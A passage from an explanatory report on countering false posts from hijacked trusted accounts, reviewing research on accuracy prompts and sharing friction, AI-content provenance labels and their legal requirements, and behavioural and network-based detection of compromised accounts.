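Another Twitter prompt asked users whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of interventions, cites Twitter's report that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often. Facebook added a similar prompt a year after Twitter did. People who open an article may still share it, and the prompt would not affect a false one-sentence warning posted without a link.

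Accuracy prompts have by far the most research behind them. They ask people to consider whether a post is true, often by having them rate one unrelated headline. In an early field experiment, published in 2021, Pennycook and colleagues sent such a request in private messages to Twitter users who had recently shared links to false or hyperpartisan sites. The review also cites an analysis in which Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10%.

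Results from other settings vary. In *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (2022), the prompt cut the sharing of false posts by 4.9% and left the sharing of true posts unaffected. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) found that asking people to judge a headline made them less willing to share both true and false headlines, with a larger drop for false ones. These experiments usually show participants equal numbers of true and false posts. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (Butler, Prike and Ecker, 2024) tested the prompts on 1,387 participants with a smaller, more realistic share of false posts, and found that they still worked.

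All of these results except those from the Twitter messages rely heavily on what people say they would share. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two much larger tests of real behaviour, one run by researchers at Meta.

| | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 33 million | 75,763 |
| Prompts | About 3 over three weeks | About 3 a day for at least eight days |
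| Fall in the chance of sharing misinformation | 2.6% in the hour after the first prompt | 3.7% to 6.3% over the campaign |

The reductions occurred among people who had shared misinformation before the test. On Facebook, the researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks, which suggests that people quickly forget the prompt. They delivered the prompts as adverts that users could scroll past, so a message at the moment of sharing might work better.

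*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested prompts on people who had just chosen to share false posts. After a prompt modelled on existing ones, 77.9% still shared, compared with 69.8% after a prompt to consider other people's perspectives and 66.3% after one that distracted them. These falls of 22% to 34% are upper limits on the prompts' effect, since some people would change their answer simply because they were asked twice.

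Researchers have also simulated how accuracy prompts would affect a whole network. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues modelled several measures together on Twitter, but without a follower network or a feed algorithm. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello included a simple feed. They fitted their model to Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, then added accuracy prompts with effects taken from experiments. In the simulation, the prompts reduced retweeting modestly and hardly changed how far audiences were divided into separate camps. Switching to a chronological feed reduced retweeting by a similar amount but also reduced that division.

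In the Italian model, users have no chance of retweeting an outlet they ignored the month before, so the model can't show how a shocking report from a hijacked newspaper would spread beyond the paper's regular sharers.

### When readers trust the hijacked source

Prompts might backfire if thinking about the source makes people more confident in it. A resident who pauses over the water warning and asks "Is this from a reliable outlet?" will answer yes. No known trial has tested prompts on false posts from hijacked trusted accounts, but several results are relevant.

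Accuracy prompts work only where people already doubt the content, as Lin and Pennycook note from earlier experiments. A trusted sender probably reduces that doubt, as the Media Insight Project's experiment suggests. The prompt should therefore be less effective against a false post from the newspaper than against the same post from a stranger.

Friction on resharing could also increase the sharing of a deceptive post. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections. They compared fact-checks, an extra confirmation click, a prompt to consider the content carefully, and a message warning people about misinformation. The warning message worked best, reducing the sharing of false posts while increasing the sharing of true ones. But a fake alert from a newspaper's hijacked account looks like a true post to readers. If the message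 made people 5% more likely to share the alert, R, the average number of further exposures each exposure leads to, would rise from 0.5 to 0.525, and total exposures would rise from 200,000 to about 211,000.

Prompts could increase sharing of believable false posts, but the evidence for this is weak. In the Facebook and African studies, prompts had no detectable effect on other or true posts, so they would most likely have no effect on a believable false post either. The evidence on AI-generated video is slightly more worrying. In *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (2024), a prompt made people less willing to share a fake headline but, if anything, slightly more willing to share a harmless deepfake. The increase was not statistically significant, and the video gave viewers little reason to worry about its accuracy.

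Stricter versions have the same weakness. *Self-certification* describes a system that lets people share a post only after they have rated it as true. Residents who believe the newspaper would honestly rate its posts as true and could then share them. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) adds prompts to SimSoM, the feed model that Truong and colleagues built. In one version, simulated users who have seen a prompt learn to choose posts by quality rather than popularity. Real people who learned to do this might well choose posts from their local newspaper.

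Measures that simply make sharing harder don't depend on readers doubting a post. Twitter's quote prompt reduced sharing of mainstream news, and a forwarding limit applies whether or not people believe the message. These measures should work about as well on a hijacked account as on any other. A prompt could also give readers a reason for doubt that the post itself doesn't contain, such as a notice that someone had logged in to a newspaper's account from a new device an hour earlier. No known trial has tested this approach, which differs from asking readers to judge the source.

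### What friction costs

A plain obstacle also slows true messages. If the town's water really were contaminated, a 20% fall in resharing would reduce the genuine warning's exposures by the same 33,000. It would also slow the denial of a false warning. A delay on the posting account is worse in an emergency, because it holds back the first 100,000 exposures as well. A real warning at two in the morning would trigger the same checks as a hijacker's post, because it is unusual, urgent and sent to a large audience, and the second approver may be asleep. Exempting newspapers and emergency services would remove the protection from the accounts whose false warnings people are most likely to act on.

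Friction also reduces activity on platforms. Pisani and colleagues say that any fall in engagement weighs against a company adopting a measure. Twitter kept one prompt, which reduced sharing by a fifth, for eight weeks. Accuracy prompts seem to reduce activity less. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* found that they improved the quality of the news people shared without reducing likes or the sharing of social posts. They are also easier to defend politically. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that measures aimed at individuals raise fewer free-speech concerns than changes to whole systems, although systemic changes could be more effective.

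Users may learn to click through prompts without reading them. The one-word quote tweets suggest that many people typed something just to get past Twitter's prompt. Lin and Pennycook's Twitter campaign used 50 different videos to keep people from ignoring them, and lasted little more than a week. A login check before every post would encourage the same habit, and an account owner who approves requests without reading them might approve one from a hijacker.

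Using friction only in rare cases reduces lost activity and makes users less likely to click through it out of habit. WhatsApp does this by limiting forwarding to one chat at a time only for messages that have already been forwarded many times. A similar rule for a newspaper's public post would come too late to affect the followers who saw the original.

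## Provenance labels on content from a hijacked account

A provenance label is a notice or signed record that shows how a piece of content was made or who published it. Labels give readers information and leave the decision to them, whereas friction slows the sharing of a post regardless of its content. Platforms and lawmakers have concentrated on labels for AI-generated content. These may help when a hijacker posts an AI-generated picture, but they can't show that the poster isn't the account's owner.

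### How a signed record works

The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. Suppose the newspaper's hijacker illustrates the water warning with an AI-generated photograph of brown water running from a kitchen tap, and the image generator supports the standard.

1. The generator writes a set of statements about the file, known as assertions. They might include the name of the tool, the date and the fact that it used generative AI.
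2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the picture data changes, and adds it to the record. This ties the record to that exact picture.
3. It gathers the statements into a claim and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.
4. If someone later edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program can add a new manifest that refers to the earlier one.

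A viewer's app then checks the record in the order C2PA specifies. It finds the most recent manifest and the claim inside it, and checks the signature, the time-stamp, and whether the issuer has revoked the signer's credential. Next it checks the assertions and the records of any earlier files that went into the picture. Finally, it compares the picture with the hash. This check fails if someone has changed the picture without updating the record.

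*Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft companion specification, says the signature on a provenance record normally comes from the company whose software or hardware made the record. A valid signature on the tap picture would therefore be good evidence that a particular company's generator made it, but no evidence of who typed the prompt. The credentials also don't show whether the record's contents are true. C2PA (2025) says they show only whether the provenance information is well formed.

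The record is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it. Platforms also re-encode uploads to save space, which changes the data so that the old hash no longer matches, and many discard the record altogether. The tap picture then looks like any picture that never had a record. A "soft binding", which is a watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance, can help. According to imgkey, a website about image credentials, it can survive moderate changes that break an exact hash. An app could use it to look up the lost record if someone has kept a copy.

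### Watermarks, detectors and declarations

An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern that a generator hides in the content itself. It is harder to lose than an attached record, but a hijacker can choose a generator that adds no watermark, so a checking tool would find nothing.

AI detectors look for traces that generators leave by accident, so they don't need the cooperation of a generator's developer. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested one existing detector on 400 images. It detected 73% of fully generated images but only 35% of real photographs partly edited with AI, and it wrongly flagged 3% of the real images in the first set and 6% in the second. A hijacker who adds dead fish to a real photograph of the reservoir would therefore probably go undetected. If one image in ten on a platform involved AI, about four in ten of the images the detector flagged would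 be real. The test was small, and the platforms' own detectors may be better or worse.

The poster can also declare that AI was involved. Most large platforms require this for realistic content, but a hijacker has no reason to comply. Even honest declarations can contain errors. In LeeYouk's study, 15 creators filled in detailed disclosure forms for images supplied by the researchers, and one chose "audio cleanup" for all three images, although none had sound.

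| Method | Who supplies the signal | How a hijacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The company that made the generator or editing program | Take a screenshot |
| Watermark | The company that made the generator | Use a generator without one |
| Automated detection | The platform | Edit a real photograph, or use a generator the detector handles badly |
| Declaration | The person posting | Say nothing |

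### How the content was made and who is posting it

Neither an AI label nor a verification badge shows who is currently posting from an account. The label shows how the content was made, and the badge shows, at best, who owned the account when the platform issued the badge.

| | Made with AI | Made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper posts it | An illustration, labelled if the newspaper is honest | An ordinary report, no label |
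| A hijacker posts it | A deepfake, labelled only if a signal survives | A false sentence or a real photo with a false caption, no label |

An AI label can distinguish AI-generated posts from other posts, but not the account owner's posts from a hijacker's. The account's badge can't distinguish any of them because it appears on every post. An honest newspaper that labels an AI illustration may therefore look less reliable than a hijacker who reuses an old photograph of a burst pipe. The false tweet from the Associated Press's account was plain text, written years before modern language models, so even a perfect AI label would not have affected it.

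LeeYouk's prototype adds another signal that a hijacker would inherit. Each creator's profile shows how many of their posts involved AI and how many of those they disclosed. Of the 15 viewers who tried it, 14 said it influenced how far they trusted a post. If the feature became common, accounts with a perfect disclosure record would be more attractive targets, because the record would make a hijacker's undisclosed fake more believable.

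### How often platforms apply labels

An AI label can help only if the platform applies it. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube did so in August and September 2026. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them from an empty account. Fifteen of the files had detectable machine-readable signals. After 24 hours, the researchers recorded which posts had an automatic AI label.

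| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

These uploads were an easy test because the researchers did not try to hide anything. Leaving out the two files that had only a visible watermark raises the share labelled to only 65% (34 of 52), so platforms missed about a third of the uploads that had standard signals. TikTok labelled neither of the files made with OpenAI's tools. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for survived uploading, but the platforms removed most of the attached records, so a fake downloaded from one platform and reposted on another is harder to label the second time.

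The same team also collected 10,722 public posts and checked 500 of them by hand. They searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" to find posts on subjects where deception could do serious harm, and found 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of these had a platform label (33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 47%). Across the whole hand-checked sample, which included posts found with AI-related search words, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they could see clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes, which may have had labels less often.

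Labelling seems to be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an audit from June 2025 in which about half of the AI-generated posts on TikTok and under a quarter of those on Instagram had a label. Creators had added most of those labels, but only about 40% of the labels on the two platforms in the 2026 data. The audits used different samples and definitions, so they are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

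The audit doesn't show whether labels would appear quickly enough during a hijacking, because the researchers checked their uploads only after a day. The Associated Press's false tweet did its damage within minutes. In the audit, 40% of the labels on Instagram and 18% on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, where a reader has to tap to find them. YouTube also lets creators remove labels added by its internal detector, though not labels based on more reliable signals, so a hijacker could presumably remove the detector's labels too.

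### What labels do to belief

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts each. Each post combined a real or AI-generated image with a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, and a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. In the last group, a third of the posts were mislabeled, so some AI images had no label and some real images had one.

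When an AI image illustrated a false claim, people believed the claim 17.9% of the time if the image had no label and 15.1% of the time if it did, a drop of about a sixth. The labels also affected other posts. The next table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none, using odds calculated from the study's statistical model.

| Image | Claim | Odds of judging the claim correctly when the feed had labels |
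|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Up by about a quarter |
| AI-generated | True | Down by about a fifth |
| Real | False | Down by about a seventh |
| Real | True | No clear change |

Participants seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and, to a lesser extent, the lack of a label as "true". Overall, the labels made them slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers had hoped the labels might make people think harder about every post, but found no sign that they did.

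Pennycook and colleagues described a similar problem with fact-checking warnings in 2020. People trusted posts without a warning more because they assumed someone had checked them, which the researchers called the implied truth effect. AI labels help a hijacker in the same way. Labels on other people's posts make a false claim beside a real photograph more credible, and presumably do the same for an AI picture whose provenance signals the hijacker has removed. This advantage may grow as platforms label more AI content.

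Labels also made people doubt the true claims in the second row of the table, which were accurate statements with AI illustrations. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels reduced trust in headlines, even true or human-written ones, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole article. If the town's water really were contaminated and the newspaper used a labelled AI picture to show residents how to boil it, some might dismiss the warning.

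None of these experiments varied how much people trusted the sender. Höltervennhoff and colleagues blurred the names on the posts to avoid bias. LeeYouk told viewers that they already followed every creator in the feed, so there were no unfamiliar creators for comparison. A trusted name might weaken the label's effect, since the Indiana students who received phishing emails from "friends" paid little attention to other warning signs. Or it might strengthen the effect, because readers would be surprised to see an AI label on a report from their local newspaper.

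If the effect stayed the same, it would be modest. In the earlier example, 30% of the newspaper's followers believed the hijacker's warning and 20% of people believed the same warning from a stranger. A label that cut belief by a sixth would reduce the newspaper's figure to about 25%, so the labelled fake would still convince a larger share of people than an unlabelled one from the stranger. If the platform labelled only a third of such fakes, labels would reduce the number of followers deceived from 30,000 by an average of about 1,700 per fake.

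### What labels do to sharing

Labels seem to affect sharing less than belief, although the findings conflict. LeeYouk summarises work by Wittenberg and colleagues, who compared labels about how a post was made ("AI-generated") with labels about its potential to mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. The AI labels alone hardly changed people's intention to engage with a post, while labels about the potential to mislead, or a mixture of the two, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Rijsbosch and colleagues, however, cite two studies from 2026 that found lower engagement with content labelled as AI. If labels do reduce engagement, honest creators have a reason not to use them.

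In LeeYouk's own study, published in November 2026, 15 viewers looked through a feed of nine posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Afterwards they rated three examples out of five.

| Image | How credible | How likely to share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Partly AI-generated | 2.33 | 1.73 |
| Not AI-generated | 4.27 | 3.40 |

The gap is large, but the study can't separate the effect of the label from that of the picture, because the three images showed different things and there was no group without labels. Its more useful finding is that disclosing the use of AI doesn't guarantee that viewers will trust the content. In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but did not trust the image. One viewer said they would trust AI-generated content less "even if it's proactively disclosed by the publisher".

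A verdict on whether a claim is accurate appears to influence sharing more than a provenance label does. In the experiment by Hoq and colleagues, participants who saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline rated those marked "accurate" as the most believable and those marked "inaccurate" as the least, and their willingness to share followed the same pattern. But a platform has to know that a hijacker's claim is false before it can give such a verdict, and in the first minutes it usually knows, at most, how the picture was made.

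### Signing by the publisher

The newspaper could instead sign its own posts. *Identity Assertion* describes how a person or organisation can use a C2PA record to prove control of a digital identity and document their part in making the file. The newspaper would keep its secret signing key outside its social media account, perhaps on a device in the newsroom. An editor would sign each picture or article before posting it, and readers' apps would check the signature against the newspaper's public credential. Someone who stole only the account's password could still post the water warning, but without the newspaper's signature.

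This is the only kind of provenance label discussed here that directly addresses who is posting, and it works whether or not the hijacker uses AI. It would probably have stopped the hijackers of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) account, who controlled nothing of the agency's except a phone number. It might have failed at the Associated Press (AP), because the attackers had been phishing on the company's network, where the AP might have kept the key. If a thief took the key, the AP would have to get its credential revoked before readers' apps could reject the thief's posts.

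The signature would have to cover the words as well as the picture. Otherwise, a hijacker could put a false caption on a photograph that the newspaper had signed years earlier. The app would correctly report a valid signature, and only a reader who checked the timestamp would notice a problem. Plain text posts would need signatures too, because many false alerts are a single sentence.

A missing signature is a useful warning only if the newspaper signs nearly every post. Suppose it posts 50 times a day and staff forget to sign 5% of the posts. About 900 posts a year would go out unsigned, perhaps none from a hijacker, and readers would learn to ignore missing signatures. Staff are probably most likely to forget during breaking news, so a genuine emergency warning might go out unsigned.

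Readers would also have to notice that the signature is missing, and no known experiment has tested whether they do. The research on AI labels is discouraging, since participants tended to find posts without a label more believable, and a missing signature would have to make a post less believable. In the running example, if one follower in ten noticed the missing signature and disregarded the post, the hijacker would still convince 27,000 followers instead of 30,000.

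Software could check for missing signatures so that readers don't have to. Web browsers already refuse to load a website without encryption if the site has promised always to use it. Similarly, a newspaper could tell the platform that it signs everything, and the platform could then hold back any unsigned post or put a warning on it. Changing that setting would have to require the signing key, or a hijacker would switch it off. The setting would also have to be out of reach of the platform's support staff, because an attacker could go through them, as the Twitter hijackers did in 2020. This arrangement suits organisations that can look after a key, but someone with 90 followers is unlikely to set it up.

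### What the law requires

The European Union's main rules on labelling AI-generated content are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks on its output. People or organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this visibly. The disclosure duty also covers AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. A warning about drinking water would be such a text.

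The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave companies until 2 December 2026 to mark content from systems already on the market before 2 August, according to its text on EUR-Lex. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test in September, before the deadline, so more AI content may be marked now. But most of their test files were already marked, and the platforms still missed many of them.

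The AI Act's marking and disclosure duties apply to those who provide or use the AI, not to the social media platforms that spread its output. The Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks to society, but Rijsbosch and colleagues note that it doesn't directly require them to use it. The disclosure duty is of little use against a hijacker, who is already breaking the law by entering the account.

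California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026, and lawmakers changed it within weeks. The amending law, SB 1000, took effect immediately on 30 September (CalMatters, 2026). It removed the threshold of more than a million monthly users, so smaller providers now have to comply. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible, and offer a free tool that checks for it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. The disclosure rule doesn't cover text, so a written warning about the water would need no mark.

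The next stage, set out in *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (AGORA, 2025), applies to platforms with more than two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, they must detect standard provenance data, let users inspect it, and show whether a digital signature is available. They must not knowingly strip provenance data or signatures where it is technically feasible to keep them. If platforms comply, this would end much of the loss that Rijsbosch and colleagues observed. It would also remove one obstacle to publisher signing, since a newspaper's signature would survive the upload and readers could find it. The law does not require a platform to warn anyone when an account that normally signs its posts publishes one without a signature.

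## Detecting a hijacked account from its behaviour and its network

A platform can look for signs that someone other than the owner is using an account, such as unfamiliar software or messages to people the owner has never contacted. This works without the hijacker's cooperation or any effort from readers. Detection is difficult because owners also change their habits and hijacked accounts are rare.

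### Comparing a post with the account's habits

COMPA, the detector that Egele and colleagues built, learns an account's habits from its past posts and scores each new post by how far it departs from them. It needs at least ten past posts and tracks seven habits:

- the hour at which the account posts;
- the application that sends the post, such as Twitter's website or a newsroom's scheduling tool;
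- the language;
- the topic, judged from hashtags;
- the web domains that its links lead to;
- the users it addresses directly;
- how often those users belong to the same local network, which the researchers could check only on Facebook.

COMPA scores the hour, application and language of each post separately, from 0 (normal) to 1 (never seen before). Suppose an account has posted 12 times in English and 9 times in German, an average of 10.5 posts per language. A new English post scores 0 for language because 12 is above the average. A German post scores 1 minus German's share of past posts, or 1 − 9/21 ≈ 0.57. A Russian post scores 1.

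Many posts have no link, hashtag or mention, so COMPA scores these features differently. If the account has linked to a domain before, a new link to it scores 0. A link to a new domain gets a score equal to the share of the account's past posts that had no link, so the score is high for an account that seldom posts links.

COMPA then adds up the scores, giving more weight to the habits that best separated malicious posts from harmless ones in a labelled sample. On Twitter, the application used to post had the largest weight, 3.3 out of a total of about 7.5, followed by direct mentions at 1.4. A post violates the account's profile if its total passes a threshold.

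The false tweet about the White House from the Associated Press's hijacked account stood out mainly for how it was posted and for its missing link. The hijackers used Twitter's website, while the agency normally posted through a publishing tool called SocialFlow. The tweet also lacked the link to further information that the agency consistently included. Its language and time of posting were normal.

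Well-known accounts suit COMPA because their staff tend to post in the same way every day. Egele and colleagues ran it on the latest 100 tweets from each of 78 company and news accounts. It flagged no tweets from 28 accounts and at most two from each of another 20. But it flagged 47 from The Guardian, perhaps because several people using different software ran that account.

COMPA also flagged the hijackers' posts in four real cases: the AP tweet, a false report of President Obama's assassination from a Fox News account in 2011, a warning against Microsoft's email products from Skype's account in 2014, and a false report of an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta from Yahoo News the same year. Because the researchers had set COMPA's threshold to catch these four posts, the result is weak evidence that it would catch others. The Skype case shows that automatic detection would help most at times like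 New Year's Day, when the hijackers posted the message. Users retweeted it more than 8,000 times before the company removed it.

A hoax provides a more independent test of COMPA. In July 2013 the restaurant chain Chipotle posted 12 strange messages on Twitter and pretended that someone had hijacked its account. News sites believed it, but COMPA did not flag the messages, because Chipotle had posted them through its usual software and their only unusual feature was a lack of mentions.

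Even a 2% error rate would give a newspaper that posts 50 times a day one false alarm a day. That is tolerable if the platform only asks staff to confirm the post, but not if it locks the account.

### Grouping similar posts

Ordinary people are less predictable than companies. When the researchers checked the latest tweet from each of 64,368 randomly chosen users, 4% of the tweets violated the user's profile. For ordinary accounts, COMPA therefore groups posts from the same hour that share four consecutive words or the same link, and raises an alarm only if enough posts in a group violate their accounts' profiles.

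The required share of violations falls as the group grows, from 67% for a group of 30 posts to 32% for a group of 100 and 10% for any group larger than about 144. If honest posts violated their profiles 4% of the time, independently of one another, 20 violations in a group of 30 would practically never happen by chance. Some honest apps cause false alarms because they post near-identical messages for many new users, as a running app does after each run. COMPA exempts such an app if many people have used it for a long time.

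Egele and colleagues ran COMPA on 1.4 billion tweets from three months of 2011. Grouping the tweets by text flagged 343,229 accounts, an estimated 3.6% of which were innocent. This differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that a detector flags. On 106 million older Facebook posts, COMPA flagged 11,499 accounts, again with 3.6% of them innocent.

Grouping makes the alerts far more reliable, but it can't detect a hijacker who uses one ordinary account. If someone takes over a cousin's account and asks her 90 followers for money, no other account posts anything similar. COMPA can protect a single famous account, but it protects ordinary accounts only when attackers use many of them for the same campaign.

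### Why trust rankings miss hijacked accounts

Another approach ignores what accounts post and looks at how they connect. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe SybilRank, which they designed for networks where friendship is mutual. It works in three steps:

1. Staff verify some accounts by hand, and the system divides a fixed amount of trust among them.
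2. In each round, every account passes its trust to its friends in equal shares. An account with 100 units and four friends gives each of them 25. The rounds stop before the trust has spread evenly across the network.
3. The system divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. Those at the bottom are probably fake.

The method assumes that fake accounts have few links to real users, because winning and keeping real friends takes effort. As a result, little trust reaches the fake accounts before the rounds stop.

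The researchers tested SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with about 11 million users. Manual checks of samples suggested that about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with 5% of user-reported accounts. Staff could check those 200,000 accounts in about 570 hours, while finding the same number of fakes through user reports would take about 10,300 hours. Further up the ranking, the share of fakes dropped to about 50% and then 10%, because some fake accounts had made many real friends.

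A hijacked account breaks the method's assumption because all its links are real. If a hijacker takes over an account on Tuesday, its friends still pass it the same trust on Wednesday as on Monday. The hijacked account may also distort other accounts' rankings, because it passes trust to any fake account it befriends.

*Integro* addresses the related weakness that some real users accept friend requests from fake accounts. It predicts which users are likely to do so and gives their links less weight before ranking accounts. Boshmaf (2016) reports that its precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. But it is designed to rank real accounts above fake ones, so a hijacked real account would probably still rank high.

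A graph neural network learns which patterns of links matter instead of relying on a fixed rule. It describes each account with a list of numbers, then repeatedly combines that list with those of the account's neighbours, so after two rounds the list also reflects the neighbours' neighbours. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) cites many such models for finding bots and spammers. A model trained to separate fake accounts from real ones would probably put the newspaper's hijacked account among the real ones, as SybilRank does.

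The method may be more useful for hijackings if the graph also includes devices, posts and times. *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection* (2025) covers graphs with different kinds of points, and cites work on shopping fraud, network intrusion and fake news. In such a graph, a new device that logged in to the newspaper's account and to 50 other recently hijacked accounts would stand out, even if each account's friendships looked normal.

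### Network signals that change after a hijacking

The owner's old links don't help detect a hijacking, but new friend requests to strangers can, because the platform can see who receives them and how those people respond. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook system that uses these signals to detect new fake accounts after only a few friend requests. SybilEdge was designed for new users, so it is an inference that it would also work on an old account that suddenly starts making new friends.

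A hijacker may also change the account itself. Elmas found that accounts were more likely to take on a new identity after a period of inactivity and the deletion of old tweets. Elmas also bought retweets on the black market and found that they came from compromised accounts. These accounts differed from the bots studied in earlier research, so detectors built for fake accounts might miss them.

Attackers who use many accounts often make them act together. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which Facebook and Instagram used to find such groups. Two actions match if they involve the same internet address or target, such as a page to like, and happen within a set time, such as an hour. To score how similar two accounts are, the system divides the number of matches between them over a week by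 their total number of actions, counting each matched pair once. Two accounts that each took 20 actions would score 18/22, or 0.82, if 18 matched, and 1/39, or 0.03, if only one did.

SynchroTrap then groups similar accounts into clusters. A rush to reshare a real water warning should not by itself create a cluster, because the people who reshare it do different things during the rest of the week.

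In one month of 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff checked samples and judged over 99% of the accounts malicious. In the areas where Facebook had other detectors, they had missed at least 70% of the accounts. However, the team kept only clusters of more than about 200 accounts, so the system would not detect a single newspaper's hijacked account.

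Many of the accounts the detector caught may have been hijacked. Among those used to install dishonest apps, reviewers attributed 43% to malware, 21% to social engineering (tricking the owner) and 29% to fake accounts. These percentages match 6, 3 and 4 out of 14, so the reviewers may have classified as few as 14 accounts.

The researchers also checked the accounts' SybilRank rankings. Some ranked in the middle or near the top, especially those that uploaded spam photos, presumably because attackers wanted accounts with many friends who would see the photos. But 80% of the accounts that installed dishonest apps ranked in the lowest quarter. If most of those accounts were hijacked, many of their owners must have had weak connections, and a trust ranking may flag such victims by accident.

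Because hijackings also cluster among neighbours, a platform that has confirmed a few victims can watch their contacts more closely.

### Phishing from a colleague's account

*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of misuse of hijacked email accounts, shows how several of these signals work together. The researchers examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018, and found 1,902 phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. They had chosen 23 of the organisations because of known attacks and the other 69 at random. Ten of the randomly chosen organisations (14%) had at least one attack in the seven months.

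Their detector looks for emails that carry a suspicious link and go to an unusual set of people. The training process gave the clues these weights:

| Clue | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| How obscure the linked website is worldwide | 42% |
| Number of recipients | 34% |
| How far the list of recipients differs from any list used in the past month | 17% |
| Words typical of phishing | 6% |
| How rarely the organisation's staff link to the website | 1% |

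The researchers trained the detector on emails from 52 organisations between April and June, then tested it on later emails from all 92. It found 96 of the 110 known attacks (87.3%), including 49 that nobody had reported. It raised 316 false alarms among 87 million emails, or under four per million, but attacks were so rare that only 23% of its alerts were correct. The false alarms may still be manageable, since 82 of the 92 organisations had ten or fewer in four months.

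The reported detection rate is probably too high, because attacks that neither the staff nor the detector noticed aren't counted as misses. The detector also ignores emails without links, so it would not catch a plain-text request for money.

Older detectors raised far more false alarms. Ho and colleagues cite one that used patterns in the network of senders and recipients and had a false positive rate of 20–40%. At 20%, an organisation whose staff sent 20,000 emails a day would get about 4,000 false alerts. Another, which profiled each employee's timing and writing style, had a rate of 1–10%.

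The number and choice of recipients were useful clues. More than 94% of the hijackers in the study emailed over 100 people each. About 41% wrote mainly to people with no close tie to the account's owner, and 25% wrote to colleagues across the whole organisation. The choice of recipients is a weaker clue for the 29% who wrote to at least a third of the owner's recent contacts, since the owner would normally write to the same people.

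Timing was a weak clue. Only 18 of the 180 attacks came at an hour of the day when the owner had sent nothing in the previous month, and another 15 came from accounts that had sent nothing all month. The other 147 came at hours when the owner had sent messages, and 98% of all attacks took place on weekdays.

Few hijackers used the owner's old messages. Only 7% of the attacks mentioned anything specific to the recipient or organisation, and just three of the 180 addressed the recipient by name. In most attacks, the hijacker claimed either that someone had shared a document or that there was a problem with the recipient's account. Even so, at least 17 hijackers (11%) compromised other employees' accounts, 23 in all. The researchers counted a success only if the colleague received the phishing email and later sent a related one, so they probably missed some.

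The typical successful hijacker reached 542 colleagues for each additional account hijacked. Some hijackers put in more effort than their generic emails suggest. They answered from 27 of the 107 hijacked accounts that received replies, to reassure the person asking. In 30 accounts, someone deleted the phishing emails or related messages within 30 seconds. Recipients can't see these deletions, but an email provider can use them as another warning sign.

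### Why most alerts can be wrong

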